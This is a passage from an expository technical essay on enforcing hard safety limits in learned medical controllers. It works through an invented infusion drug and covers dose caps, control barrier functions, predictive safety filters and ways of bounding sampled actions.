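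The second theorem shows that caution does not always keep losses low. Suppose a run has T rounds, every case is at distance T from the familiar ones, and the learner is equally likely to be in a good world, where committing always earns 1, or a bad world, where it earns 1 − LT. A learner that abstains does not find out which world it is in. With L = 1 and 1,000 rounds, a single commitment in the bad world loses 999, almost as much as the learner could earn over the whole run in the good world. A learner that ever commits therefore loses at least 499.5 on average, and one that never commits loses 500. Both losses grow in proportion to T, so no algorithm can guarantee that the average loss per round shrinks to zero.

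Learning is possible when some cases are familiar. Liaw and Plaut's algorithm draws a ball around the familiar cases and always abstains outside it. The ball's radius is ln T, where T is the number of rounds (about 9 for 10,000 rounds). The algorithm divides the ball into small cubes and commits in each one until the average reward there is clearly negative, then abstains in that cube from then on. If the cases are independent draws from a fixed distribution, regret grows more slowly than T, but only slightly more slowly when each case has many measurements.

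The algorithm still makes harmful mistakes inside the ball, but they are small enough for a long run of good rounds to offset. Offsetting them is reasonable if the loss is money, but much less so for patients, because treating later patients well does not repair the harm to an earlier one.

Caution also reduces reward when the danger is small. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) tested learners on a choice among several options. In risky worlds, the option that looked best sometimes led to a loss of 1,000 units. Learners that wrongly assumed the world was mostly safe kept choosing it and often suffered that loss. But when only 1% of worlds were risky, the cautious learner lost substantially more reward than the others.

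### Asking someone who knows

A learner can also ask a mentor, such as a supervising doctor, for help. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) score each round by the chance of avoiding catastrophe and multiply these chances. Good rounds then can't make up for a fatal one, as they could if the chances were added.

The paper first proves that, in the worst case, a learner that asks the mentor questions in a shrinking share of rounds is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would. The proof divides the possible cases into many sections and sets the right action in each independently, so the learner cannot use an answer about one section to infer the right action in another.

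With a million rounds, 10,000 sections and L = 1, a learner that asks 1,000 questions has to guess in at least 90% of the sections, and half its guesses will be wrong. A wrong guess carries an average risk of only 1 in 40,000, but the learner's chance of getting through all million rounds is at best about 1 in 77,000.

The learner can do better if the mentor's rule belongs to a family simple enough for ordinary algorithms to learn when no catastrophe is possible. It then follows such an algorithm, but asks the mentor whenever the current case is not close to one in which the mentor chose the action the learner is about to take. As the number of rounds grows, the share of rounds in which it asks goes to zero, and so does its extra risk compared with the mentor.

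The 2025 paper extends this to problems in which actions permanently change later states and the learner must also earn a high reward. It is mainly a proof that such learning is possible. If ten numbers describe each state, the number of questions grows as T^(21/22), where T is the number of decisions. For a million decisions, that is about 530,000 questions before constant factors. A learner that copies a mentor's judgement also copies the mentor's mistakes. Plaut and colleagues say that their algorithm is not ready for practical use, partly because it needs a perfect measure of how similar two states are.

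### Points of no return

Harm can become unavoidable before it happens. *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* (Fatemi, Killian and colleagues, 2021) defines a dead-end as a state from which the patient will die whatever treatment they receive, and a rescue state as one from which some sequence of treatments leads to recovery with probability one.

The slow-clearing patient from the infusion example shows how a dead-end can arise. Suppose ten hours with the drug level above 10 mg/L permanently damages an organ. If the pump runs at 12 mg/h and stops seven hours after the level passes 10 mg/L, the level is about 11.5 mg/L by then and takes nearly three more hours to fall back to 10 mg/L. Stopping any later cannot prevent the damage, even though it has not yet occurred. A controller that reacts only to the damage will therefore react too late, which is a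 reason to limit the dose beforehand.

Fatemi and colleagues look for dead-ends in past records. They train a critic with a reward of −1 for death and zero for everything else, and they set the discount factor γ to 1 so that a late death counts as much as an early one. With the sign reversed, the ideal critic's value for a treatment is the probability of death if all later care is optimal. The policy may choose a treatment with probability no greater than the remaining chance of survival, so if a treatment has an 80% chance of leading to death, the policy may choose it at most 20% of the time. This rule is much weaker than a hard cap because it excludes only treatments that are certain to be fatal. A treatment with a 10% risk of death could still make up 90% of the policy's choices.

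They applied the method to 19,611 intensive care patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. On the patients held out for testing, it flagged more than 12% of the treatments that non-survivors received 24 hours before death, with a false positive rate of 0.6%. About a third of non-survivors stayed under the most serious warning for more than eight hours, compared with 0.5% of survivors. A 2023 follow-up, *Risk Sensitive Dead-end Identification in Safety-Critical Offline Reinforcement Learning*, applied a risk-sensitive version to 6,188 patients from a newer database.

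Records can show that similar patients died under the care they received, but not that a patient was beyond saving. Fatemi and colleagues also counted patients as deaths if their treatment had stopped at their own request, and they had no data from a second hospital. Their results are better evidence that warning signs precede death than that any particular state was a true dead-end.

### Objections

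Every useful dose carries some risk, so guaranteeing that no patient will ever be harmed would rule out treatment. A hard cap guarantees only that the dose rate stays within a limit, which leaves whatever risk remains at permitted rates. Other methods can manage that risk, such as the chance constraint on failure that Brázdil and colleagues use. But small probabilities are hard to confirm, whereas the pump's log is enough to confirm that a cap was kept. To keep the risk of death below 1% over 1,000 hours, the hourly risk has to be about 1 in 100,000, and supporting that figure from experience alone would take roughly 300,000 hours of treatment without a death.

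A more serious objection is that withholding treatment can also cause irreversible harm. Fatemi and colleagues cite evidence that treating sepsis within 10 to 180 minutes of suspected onset reduces deaths, so a controller that falls back on a zero dose could push a patient into a dead-end. Liaw and Plaut's guarantee does not cover this case because it assumes that abstaining is always safe. If too much or too little of a drug can kill, a cap protects only against overdose, and software that blocks a needed dose can do harm. The controller then also needs a lower limit, or a clinician who can take over. Fatemi and colleagues warn that doctors should never use their method on its own to deny anyone treatment.

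Setting a cap also requires knowledge that the learner may have no safe way to acquire. *When Can Safe Controllers Adapt?* (Saligrama, 2026) shows this with a device that may be healthy or worn. Each command u earns a reward of u and, if the device is worn, uses up some of a fixed safety margin. The learner can tell the two conditions apart from noisy measurements, but these are informative only when commands are larger, and larger commands use up a worn device's margin fastest.

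Suppose the largest command is 1, the margin is 1, and each command u uses u² of the margin if the device is worn. The measurement then averages u in a worn device and zero in a healthy one, with noise of standard deviation 1. Over 1,000 rounds, a controller could earn 1,000 on a healthy device, but only about 32 if it always allows for wear. To keep the chance of damaging a worn device to one in a million, the controller needs about 14 nats of evidence (the natural-logarithm unit of information) before it issues commands that would exceed a worn device's margin. Within that margin it can gather only half a nat, however long it waits. By Saligrama's bound, every controller that safe must lose at least about 290 of the 1,000 on average when the device is healthy.

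Learning works better when the controller can repeat a safe experiment. In Saligrama's braking example, braking as hard as possible is both safe and informative, and regret grows only slightly faster than the square root of T. Infusing a drug that the body clears is closer to this case, because doctors can start at a low rate, measure the drug level and adjust. A drug that does permanent damage with every dose is more like the worn device, because each experiment uses up part of the margin.

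Phase I cancer trials are an exception. They aim to find the highest dose that patients can tolerate, so nobody knows the threshold in advance, and the designers accept a set rate of serious side effects. Yuan (2026), in *Transformer-Based Reinforcement Learning for Phase I Dose Allocation*, simulated trials with a target rate of 25% or 30%. After each group of three patients, a learned policy lowered the dose, kept it or raised it by one level. The policy received a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and a penalty of 1 for a wrong one. In the main version, it also received a penalty of 0.05 for each serious side effect, so 20 of them cancelled the reward for a correct answer.

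| Method | Correct final answer | Toxicities per trial | Patients given doses above the target toxicity | Wrong early stops |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Policy with penalty | 56.1% | 6.5 | 17.7% | 3.5% |
| Policy without penalty | 59.5% | 9.8 | 35.8% | 0.4% |
| Four conventional designs | 58.8–59.6% | 8.2–8.4 | 27.1–29.3% | 0.7–0.8% |

The penalty cut toxicities by a third, but the trials found the right dose less often and more often stopped early when an acceptable dose existed. Too few toxicities can mean that a trial never reached useful doses, so an expected-cost constraint, which limits average harm, suits these trials better than a ban on toxicity. Yuan describes the penalty as a soft constraint, not a formal guarantee. The simulated trials also had hard limits. The policy could not skip a dose level, and the final rule rejected any dose whose estimated toxicity was more than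 five percentage points above the target.

### When to make a limit hard

The case for a hard limit is strongest when the harm is irreversible, a threshold is already known, and the controller has a safe alternative when it reaches the limit. If the harm is reversible, a penalty may be enough. Designers need a known threshold to have a sound basis for a cap, and a cap may replace one irreversible harm with another if the controller has no safe alternative. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) supports the last condition by proving that a learner that can fall back on a known safe policy can satisfy its safety constraint while its average loss per round shrinks to zero.

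Opioid infusions meet these conditions fairly well. An overdose can stop a patient's breathing, and a few minutes without oxygen can cause permanent brain damage. The drug naloxone reverses an overdose, but only if someone gives it in time. The threshold is hard to set because people who take opioids regularly tolerate doses that could kill others, so a cap has to depend on the patient's history or be low enough for someone with no tolerance. A lower rate may leave the patient in pain, but staff can usually treat pain in other ways. Below the cap, a penalty can still balance pain against drowsiness.

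Too much insulin can lower blood glucose enough to cause seizures, coma and death. Doctors regard a glucose level below 54 mg/dL as serious, but the dose that leads to it depends on food, exercise and the insulin still active in the body, so a useful cap has to change with the patient's state. A pump can safely stop for a while, but if it stops for too long, a person with type 1 diabetes can develop ketoacidosis, a build-up of acids in the blood that can be fatal. An insulin pump therefore needs a hard limit on the dose and another on how long it may deliver nothing.

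Doxorubicin, a cancer drug, can permanently damage the heart, and the risk rises with the total lifetime dose. Doctors commonly stop at around 450 to 550 mg per square metre of body surface. The damage can appear years after treatment, so a discounted reward would give it almost no weight, and a controller could not learn the limit by trial and error without harming patients. A hard cap on the cumulative dose fits this case well, provided that the controller's state includes how much of the allowance remains. Some patients who reach the cap can switch to another drug, but for others, stopping means giving up their best chance against the cancer. A doctor and patient may reasonably decide to exceed the usual total in such a case, but a learned controller should not be able to make that decision itself.

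## Deriving a dose limit from a toxic level

A toxicity threshold is usually a drug level in the blood, but a pump's controller sets an infusion rate. Designers need a model of how the rate changes the level to convert the threshold into a dose limit. For the invented drug, that model is dC/dt = u/V − kC, and the toxic level is 10 mg/L. Here, the first patient (V = 20 L, k = 0.1 per hour) represents a typical patient, and the second (V = 16 L, k = 0.05 per hour) represents one who clears the drug slowly.

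### A constant cap

The simplest cap is the rate at which the level would settle exactly at the threshold:

u = kV × 10

This gives 20 mg/h for the typical patient and 8 mg/h for the slow clearer. The cap requires no measurements. At 10 mg/L, the body removes the drug at least as fast as a pump running at or below the cap adds it. If the level starts at or below 10 mg/L, it therefore never exceeds 10 mg/L, however the controller varies the rate within the cap.

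The right cap depends on how fast the patient clears the drug, though. At 20 mg/h, the slow clearer's level settles at 25 mg/L. When a patient's clearance is unknown, designers can use a robust cap, computed for the most sensitive patient in a stated range. Here that cap is 8 mg/h, which protects everyone whose clearance kV is at least 0.8 litres per hour. But at 8 mg/h the typical patient's level reaches only 4 mg/L, short of the 6 mg/L target.

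Theophylline has the same problem. The FDA lists clearances of 0.27 to 1.03 millilitres per kilogram per minute for otherwise healthy adults with asthma. Adverse reactions become more common above 20 mg/L, and the cap would have to be about 0.32 mg per kilogram per hour to keep the patient with the slowest clearance at that level. The average patient would then settle at about 8 mg/L and the one with the fastest clearance at about 5 mg/L, but most studies found clinically important improvement only above 10 mg/L. The usual starting rate of 0.4 mg per kilogram per hour exceeds this cap, so its safety depends on blood tests. Pfizer states that no single dose is both safe and effective for everyone in a given population.

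### A cap that depends on the measured level

A patient with little drug in the body can safely receive more than the constant cap for a while. Suppose the controller measures the level C and then holds the rate for an hour. The level at the end of the hour is

Ce^(−k) + (u/kV)(1 − e^(−k))

Setting this equal to 10 and solving for u gives the cap for that hour:

u = kV(10 − Ce^(−k)) / (1 − e^(−k))

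We only need to check the level at the end of the hour. At a constant rate, the level either rises or falls towards u/(kV) throughout the hour, so it is highest at the start or the end.

The cap has to allow for sensor error. If the sensor may read up to 1 mg/L low, the designers calculate the cap as if the level were 1 mg/L above the reading.

| Reading | Typical patient | Slow clearer | Slow clearer, sensor up to 1 mg/L low |
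| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 mg/L | 210 mg/h | 164 mg/h | 148 mg/h |
| 6 mg/L | 96 mg/h | 70 mg/h | 55 mg/h |
| 9 mg/L | 39 mg/h | 24 mg/h | 8 mg/h |
| 10 mg/L | 20 mg/h | 8 mg/h | 8 mg/h |

In the last column, the cap stays at 8 mg/h for readings above 9 mg/L because earlier caps have kept the true level at or below 10 mg/L.

Induction shows that, under this limit, a level that starts below 10 mg/L never passes it. From any level at or below 10 mg/L, a rate of zero makes the level fall, so the controller always has at least one permitted action. Every permitted action leaves the level at or below 10 mg/L an hour later, and the same argument then applies to the next hour. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm et al., 2022) proves the general version by the same kind of induction. In its framework, a safety check may reject a harmless action but must never accept a harmful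 one, which requires a model that covers all safety-relevant behavior of the real system.

The guarantee fails if the model is wrong. Suppose the designers apply the typical patient's cap to the slow clearer, who starts with no drug in the body. The first hour at 210 mg/h takes the level to 12.8 mg/L. Later readings force the rate down, and the highest level the controller can sustain is about 10.6 mg/L. That is still toxic, but much lower than the 25 mg/L that the same mistake causes under a constant cap.

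The cap rises with both V and k, so the slow clearer's cap is safe for every patient with V of at least 16 L and k of at least 0.05 per hour. Under this robust cap, the controller can hold the typical patient at any level up to 9.3 mg/L, or 8.4 mg/L with the sensor margin, compared with 4 mg/L under the constant robust cap. Because the cap changes with the drug level, a policy trained under it should also observe that level.

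Pfizer gives a version of this calculation for theophylline loading doses:

D = (desired C − measured C) × V

For the invented drug, raising the typical patient's level from 6 to 10 mg/L at once takes 80 mg. The hourly cap is higher, at 96 mg, because the body removes some of the drug during the hour. For theophylline, Pfizer recommends aiming for a conservative level, such as 10 mg/L, because V averages 0.5 litres per kilogram but ranges from 0.3 to 0.7. If a patient with no theophylline in the body has a V of 0.3, a dose meant to reach 10 mg/L produces 16.7 mg/L, still below 20. A dose meant to reach 20 mg/L would take the same patient to 33 mg/L.

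If the sensor fails completely, the controller can fall back on the constant cap. The level is still at or below 10 mg/L at that point, and the constant cap keeps it there without further readings.

A margin does not help if the sensor measures the wrong quantity. About 40% of the theophylline in the blood is normally bound to protein, and only the unbound part is active. Less of the drug binds in patients with cirrhosis and in women late in pregnancy. The FDA warns that these patients can show signs of toxicity while their total level is in the normal range, and recommends measuring the unbound drug instead.

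### Ruling out patients with measurements

Measurements can also show which kind of patient the controller is treating. Suppose the pump starts at 8 mg/h, which is safe for both patients. After 14 hours, the model predicts a level of 3.0 mg/L in the typical patient and 5.0 mg/L in the slow clearer. The gap is slightly more than 2 mg/L, so a sensor accurate to within 1 mg/L will always rule out one of them. If it rules out the slow clearer, the constant cap can rise from 8 to 20 mg/h. Similarly, Pfizer tells clinicians giving theophylline to measure the level again one expected half-life after starting the infusion, about 8 hours in non-smoking adults, to see whether the drug is accumulating.

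Yousefi, van Heusden and colleagues (2018) tested this idea in simulation in *Reducing Conservatism in Model-Invariant Safety-Preserving Control of Propofol Anesthesia Using Falsification*. Propofol is an anaesthetic that also lowers blood pressure. They had blood pressure response models for ten at-risk patients and simulated nine of these patients, with limits on the infusion rate, the drug level (10 mg/L) and the fall in blood pressure.

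When the safety system used each patient's own model, all nine patients could be anaesthetised if their blood pressure was allowed to fall by up to 50%. With a limit of 30% or 40%, some could not. The safety system then had to protect every patient in the set without information about which one it was treating. It kept blood pressure within the 50% limit but withheld so much propofol that most patients never reached adequate anaesthesia.

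The last version compared each model's predictions with the measured blood pressure and discarded any model off by more than 17%. A few minutes of data were enough to discard the outliers, and all the simulated patients then reached adequate anaesthesia within the same limit. This guarantee depends on the patient's true model being in the set, which Yousefi and colleagues acknowledge may not be realistic. They also took the 17% threshold from the largest errors in the same ten patients, so the error for a new patient could exceed it.

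### When too little drug is also dangerous

The proof for the measured cap relied on zero always being a safe dose. Suppose a level below 5 mg/L is also dangerous, as it might be for a drug that prevents seizures. If the typical patient is at 5.2 mg/L and the pump stops for an hour, the level falls to 4.7 mg/L. Stopping is then no longer a safe fallback, and the safe action set has a lower bound above zero.

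The range of safe rates can also be empty. Holding the typical patient at 5 mg/L takes at least 10 mg/h, but the slow clearer can tolerate no more than 8 mg/h in the long run. If staff can't measure the level and don't know which patient they have, no constant rate is safe for both. Varying the rate doesn't help, because the long-run average level equals the average rate divided by the clearance.

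Frequent measurement solves this problem. With hourly readings, any rate from 10 to 86 mg/h is safe for both patients at a level of 5 mg/L, and any rate up to 8 mg/h is safe for both at 10 mg/L. With daily readings and a constant rate between them, no rate is safe for both patients at any level from 5 to 10 mg/L. At 5 mg/L, for instance, the typical patient needs at least 10.0 mg/h, but the slow clearer can receive at most 9.7 mg/h.

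Yousefi and colleagues use the term viability kernel for the set of states from which some permitted sequence of actions keeps the system within all its limits. If the kernel is empty, no controller can meet the limits. Designers then have to measure more often, learn more about the patient or accept wider limits.

### Limits on totals and on increases

A limit on each dose does not protect against repeated doses. In the typical patient, 100 mg given at once adds 5 mg/L. If the pump gives 100 mg every hour, the level just after each dose is 5, then 9.5, then 13.6 mg/L, and it climbs towards

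5 / (1 − e^(−0.1)) = 52.5 mg/L

A cap based on the measured level would prevent this, because the reading includes drug left over from earlier doses. Without measurements, the pump has to track the doses it has given.

Suppose the pump may give at most M milligrams in any 24 hours. The drug it gave in the past 24 hours adds at most M/V to the present level. The drug from the 24 hours before that has had at least a day to decay, so it adds at most (M/V)e^(−24k), and each earlier day adds less by the same factor. The total is at most M/(V(1 − e^(−24k))). Setting this equal to 10 gives the cumulative cap:

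M = 10V(1 − e^(−24k))

The cap is about 182 mg for the typical patient and 112 mg for the slow clearer. It is safe even if the pump gives the whole amount at once, provided the body contained no drug at the start. It has to apply to every rolling 24-hour period, not to calendar days. If the count reset at midnight, the pump could give 182 mg just before midnight and another 182 mg just after, raising the level to 18 mg/L.

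The cap of 182 mg a day allows for the worst possible timing, but spread evenly it is 7.6 mg/h, too little for the typical patient to reach the target. Using the same formula with a shorter period gives a smaller total but a higher average rate.

| Period | Most the pump may give in it | Average rate | Typical patient's settled level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 24 hours | 182 mg | 7.6 mg/h | 3.8 mg/L |
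| 12 hours | 140 mg | 11.6 mg/h | 5.8 mg/L |
| 6 hours | 90 mg | 15.0 mg/h | 7.5 mg/L |
| 1 hour | 19 mg | 19.0 mg/h | 9.5 mg/L |

For this drug, a limit of 90 mg in any six hours lets the patient reach the target level but rules out a toxic single dose. A limit on the 24-hour or lifetime total makes more sense when the harm depends on the total dose, as with heart damage from doxorubicin.

Pfizer distinguishes acute theophylline overdose, caused by an excessive loading dose or by an excessive rate for less than 24 hours, from chronic overdose, caused by an excessive rate for longer. One of the most common causes of chronic overdose is a normal dose in someone who clears the drug slowly. Pfizer therefore also limits the daily total to 900 mg for healthy non-smoking adults and 400 mg for people over 60 or with conditions such as heart failure, unless blood levels show that the patient needs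 more. Even 400 mg a day can be too much. In a 70 kg patient with cirrhosis and the slowest clearance that FDA lists for that disease, the blood level on that dose would settle at about 40 mg/L.

A rate-of-change limit restricts how much the infusion rate can rise from one decision to the next. It is most useful when the response is not proportional to the dose. Suppose the liver can remove at most 24 mg/h of a drug, and removes half that much when the level is 6 mg/L. An infusion of 12 mg/h then settles at 6 mg/L, 15 mg/h at 10 mg/L, and 18 mg/h at 18 mg/L, so raising the rate by 50% from 12 mg/h triples the level. For theophylline, which behaves similarly, Pfizer recommends raising a low infusion rate by about 25%, then checking the level after 24 hours in adults or 12 hours in children before adjusting the rate again.

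A rate-of-change limit gives time for a measurement but does not replace a cap, because small increases add up. Three increases of 25% take the dosing rate from 12 to 23 mg/h, above the typical patient's constant cap.

The limit should apply only to increases. Suppose an hour at 96 mg/h has just raised the typical patient's level from 6 to 10 mg/L. The rate now has to drop to 20 mg/h or less. If it could fall by only a quarter each hour, the pump would have to give 72 mg/h, and the level would reach 12.5 mg/L.

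### Sets that the system cannot leave

The argument behind these caps also applies to robots, aircraft and chemical plants. A set of states is forward invariant if a system that starts in it never leaves it. Under the caps derived above, the drug levels from 0 to 10 mg/L form a forward invariant set. A set is control invariant if, from every state in it, at least one permitted action keeps the system inside.

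*Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan et al., 2019) traces the mathematics to a theorem that Nagumo proved in the 1940s. Roughly, a set is invariant exactly when the system never moves outwards at the boundary. Let h = 10 − C, so that h is positive when the level is safe and zero at the limit. Nagumo's condition is that h must not be decreasing when h = 0. For the typical patient, this limits the dose rate to 20 mg/h at 10 mg/L but does not restrict it at 6 mg/L.

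Control barrier functions extend the condition to the whole set. The function h qualifies if, in every state, some available action satisfies

dh/dt ≥ −αh

Here α is a positive constant, although the general theory allows other increasing functions of h. The level may move towards the limit, but it has to slow down as it gets closer. For the infusion this becomes

u ≤ V(kC + α(10 − C))

With α = k, the cap is constant at kV × 10. A larger α permits higher rates when the level is low. A safety filter based on this condition replaces each proposed action with the nearest one that satisfies it. For a single infusion rate, that is the smaller of the proposed rate and the cap. Ames and colleagues also show that controllers that meet the condition return the system to the safe set if noise or a modelling error pushes it out.

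The invented drug is an easy case because its level in the blood starts to fall as soon as the pump stops. Many drugs act elsewhere, such as in the brain, where the level lags behind the blood level. Suppose the limit of 10 mg/L applies to the level E at that site, which follows dE/dt = C − E. If the blood level is 14 mg/L and the site level is 9 mg/L, the site is still within the limit. But even if the pump stops at once, the site level rises to 11.9 mg/L about an hour and a half later. Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026) make the general point in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* that meeting the constraints now does not guarantee that the system can keep meeting them. Designers have to find the smaller set of states from which it can.

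Keeping both levels at or below 10 mg/L is one safe choice, because the site level can't rise above 10 mg/L if the blood level doesn't. But this rule is stricter than necessary. It excludes a state with 12 mg/L in the blood and 2 mg/L at the site, even though stopping the pump at that point keeps the site level below 9.5 mg/L.

Hamilton–Jacobi reachability can approximate the largest safe set by working backwards from the states that break a limit. It usually does this on a grid, which needs a trillion points for six variables at 100 points per variable. Schoellig and colleagues explain that a control barrier function takes less computation to obtain but generally covers only part of the largest safe set, and that finding one for a nonlinear system is difficult.

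### Filters that plan ahead

Each time the controller proposes an action, a predictive safety filter looks for a plan that starts with that action, respects every limit and ends in a small set of states already known to be safe. If it finds one, it allows the action. Otherwise, it substitutes the closest action for which such a plan exists. This avoids computing the whole safe set in advance. For the invented drug, with a zero dose as the backup, the filter gives exactly the hourly cap derived above.

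A simpler method, model predictive shielding, tests only the plan of taking the proposed action and then switching to a fixed backup policy. If that plan fails the test, the system switches to the backup immediately. Suppose the controller proposes 100 mg/h for the typical patient at 6 mg/L. A predictive filter reduces the rate to 96 mg/h, while shielding stops the infusion for that hour.

Both methods depend on a good backup. Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Backup-Based Safety Filters*, point out that such filters often judge an action by whether the backup would work afterwards rather than whether the controller could safely continue, so they can block safe actions. When only high levels are dangerous, a zero dose is the best possible backup, and the filter blocks no safe doses. If levels below 5 mg/L are dangerous too, every plan that ends with the pump off eventually breaks the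 lower limit, so the filter rejects even a steady 12 mg/h, which would hold the typical patient at the target. A maintenance rate would be a better backup, but it has to suit the patient. Kim and colleagues also describe gatekeeper, a method that checks several possible times for switching to the backup and so intervenes less often than shielding.

Models are never exact, so a plan that looks safe may not be. *A predictive safety filter for learning-based control of constrained nonlinear dynamical systems* (2018) tightens the limits to allow for prediction errors that grow with time. If the filter finds no new plan at some step, it continues with the previous one. The true path stays within the allowed margin only with a chosen probability.

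Small errors can still leave a filter with no valid plan. If the slow-clearing patient's drug level reaches 11 mg/L, it will still be about 10.5 mg/L an hour later even with the pump off, so no infusion rate satisfies the hourly cap. *Predictive control barrier functions* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2021) adds a second planning problem for such cases. This problem uses soft constraints, so it always has a solution, and it steers the system back to states where the original filter works. For the pump, the obvious recovery plan is to stop and alert the staff.

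### Between one measurement and the next

The barrier condition assumes that the controller can adjust the rate continuously. With α = 2 per hour, the formula permits 172 mg/h for the typical patient at 6 mg/L. That rate would be safe if the pump reduced it as the level rose, but if the pump holds it for the full hour, the level reaches 13.6 mg/L. For hourly decisions, the largest safe α is k/(1 − e^(−k)), about 1.05 per hour, which makes the barrier formula identical to the hourly cap.

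Such an exact answer is rarely available for more complicated systems. In *Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems* (2021), Breeden, Garg and Panagou instead subtract a margin from the barrier condition to cover what can happen between samples. Earlier work calculated this margin from the fastest change possible anywhere in the safe set, whereas they use only the states that the system can reach before the next sample. In one version, they bound how quickly the rate of change can itself change, which at least halves the margin of their simpler method. For the typical patient at 6 mg/L, with a pump that can deliver up to 200 mg/h, the version with the smaller margin would permit about 90 mg/h, close to the exact cap of 96 mg/h.

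Clinicians don't see patients at fixed intervals, and a patient's response is partly random. Wang, Kawano and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Limited Safe Continuous-Time RL for Dynamical Medical Treatment*, let the policy choose both the treatment and the time until the next clinical interaction, when staff measure the patient's state and update the treatment. They write the safety limit as g(x) ≤ 0, where x is the patient's state. For the pump, g would be C − 10. At each interaction, their method requires

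g(x) + L[((e^(λδ) − 1)/λ)b + s e^(λδ)W] ≤ 0

The term in square brackets is an upper bound on how far the state can move before the next interaction, δ hours later. It depends on the initial speed of change b, the rate λ at which deviations may grow, a high-probability bound W on random disturbances, and the patient's sensitivity s to those disturbances. L converts this bound into a bound on the change in g. A longer gap makes the margin larger, so the policy can wait longer only if the patient is further from the limit.

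Suppose the typical patient is at 6 mg/L on 20 mg/h, with no random disturbances. The level rises at first by 0.4 mg/L per hour, and λ is 0.1. If the next interaction is in six hours, the margin is 3.3 mg/L and the plan passes. If it is in eight hours, the margin is 4.9 mg/L and the plan fails, although the true level would be only 8.2 mg/L by then and would never pass 10 mg/L. The method is cautious because it uses the absolute value of λ, which treats the body's removal of the drug as if it made deviations grow. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this is conservative for stable systems, but accept it because the formula also covers unstable ones.

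They prove that if the condition holds with high enough probability at each interaction, the patient stays within the limit throughout treatment with probability at least 1 − α, where α is now the permitted chance of failure. With at most eight interactions and a 5% chance of failure overall, each check can have at most about a 0.3% chance of failing. This is a chance constraint on the patient's state, so it is weaker than a hard cap on the dose.

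The experiments used a simulator of one patient with sepsis, built from hospital records. The limit was a blood lactate level of 8.5 mmol/L, and safety was measured only from 20 hours onwards. Each policy had eight interactions. When CPO could choose their timing, it kept the patient within the limit in all 500 test runs, but when they were equally spaced, it did so in only 0.6% of runs. Choosing the timing was not enough on its own, since a method without safety constraints that could also do so stayed within the limit in only 26% of runs.

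These tests do not fully check the theorem. Wang and colleagues replaced the calculated margin with a constant one because the varying margin made training unstable. Their data-based estimate of the margin uses the change in the patient's state from one interaction to the next, so it can miss a peak in between. The guarantee covers the trained policy but not the training, and it assumes that staff can observe the patient's full state at each interaction. The lactate limit was also lenient, since doctors consider levels above 2 mmol/L abnormal and associate levels above 4 mmol/L with significantly higher mortality.

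## Keeping every sampled action under a fixed cap

A constant cap, such as the 20 mg/h limit for the typical patient, is the easiest hard cap to build into a learned controller. The example policy draws its rate from a Gaussian with a mean of 12 mg/h and a standard deviation of 3 mg/h, so it occasionally exceeds the cap. Designers can clip each draw, squash it with tanh, draw from a Beta distribution instead, or truncate the Gaussian. All four methods keep every rate between 0 and 20 mg/h, but they differ in how well the policy learns and how often the rate ends up at the cap.

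### Four ways to bound a draw

Clipping replaces a draw x with the nearest permitted rate:

u = max(0, min(x, 20))

In the example, 0.38% of draws become exactly 20 mg/h, and the average rate barely changes.

Squashing passes each draw through tanh, an S-shaped function that levels off at −1 and 1. *Wasserstein Proximal Policy Gradient* (2026) gives the general formula, which for the pump becomes

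u = 10 + 10 tanh(x)

Here x is an inner value that the policy draws from a Gaussian. An inner mean of 0.22 and an inner standard deviation of 0.34 give rates with a mean of about 12 mg/h and a standard deviation of about 3. Because tanh stretches some parts of the Gaussian and compresses others, training has to correct the probability of each rate:

log p(u) = log p(x) − log(10(1 − tanh²x))

Tanh can greatly change the shape of the distribution. If training starts with an inner mean of 0 and an inner standard deviation of 1, the middle of the Gaussian corresponds to 10 mg/h. But the most likely rates are about 0.4 and 19.6 mg/h, because tanh packs many inner values into the narrow ranges next to the limits. *Rethinking Soft Actor-Critic in High-Dimensional Action Spaces* (2024) found that ignoring this distortion significantly lowered performance on simulated humanoid robots.

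A Beta distribution covers only the range from 0 to 1, so the policy draws y from it and sets u = 20y. The density is

p(y) = Γ(α + β) / (Γ(α)Γ(β)) × y^(α−1) (1 − y)^(β−1)

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. The policy's neural network outputs α and β instead of a mean and a standard deviation. Setting α = 5.8 and β = 3.87 reproduces the example's mean of 12 mg/h and standard deviation of 3. The most likely rate is then 12.5 mg/h, so designers who turn off sampling after training have to decide whether to use the mean or the peak.

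Truncation removes the parts of the Gaussian outside the limits and rescales the rest so that the probabilities again add up to one:

p(u) = N(u) / Z, for u from 0 to 20

N is the original Gaussian density and Z is the share of it that lies within the limits, here 0.996. To draw a rate, the software picks a number y evenly between 0 and 1 and computes

u = F⁻¹(F(0) + y(F(20) − F(0)))

where F(x) is the probability that the original Gaussian gives x or less. In the example, y = 0.99 gives 18.6 mg/h and y = 1 gives exactly 20.

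Clipping and truncation hardly differ for the example policy, but they differ noticeably once training moves the Gaussian's mean towards the cap. In the table, the standard deviation stays at 3 mg/h.

| Mean of the Gaussian | Clipped draws at exactly 20 mg/h | Average rate, clipped | Average rate, truncated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12 mg/h | 0.4% | 12.0 mg/h | 12.0 mg/h |
| 20 mg/h | 50% | 18.8 mg/h | 17.6 mg/h |
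| 26 mg/h | 98% | 20.0 mg/h | 18.9 mg/h |

A clipped policy can therefore make the cap its usual dose just by raising its mean. A Beta policy with a single peak has to become almost deterministic to keep most of its doses near the cap. For example, for 90% of its rates to exceed 19 mg/h, it needs values such as α = 45 and β = 1, which give a standard deviation of only 0.4 mg/h.

### What clipping does to the gradient

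A policy-gradient method multiplies the gradient of each sampled action's log-probability by the reward that followed the action. If an action x is drawn from a Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the gradient with respect to μ is (x − μ)/σ², so a high reward for an action above the mean raises the mean.

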